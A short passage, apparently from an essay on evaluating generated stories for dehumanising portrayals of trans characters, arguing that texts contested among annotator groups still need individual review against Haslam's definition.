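A developer could start by fixing the 12 texts, since hardly anyone would defend them. The half-machine demiman might well be among them.

But it would be a mistake to treat the other 40 as harmless. Under the narrower standard, any one group can keep a text from being counted, and a reader who already believes that trans people are deluded has little reason to notice when every trans character in a set of stories lacks judgement. Some of those texts could be dehumanising by Haslam's definition even though one group of annotators doesn't see it. Others might only express a view that trans readers reasonably find hurtful. Someone would have to read each text alongside its prompt to tell which is which.
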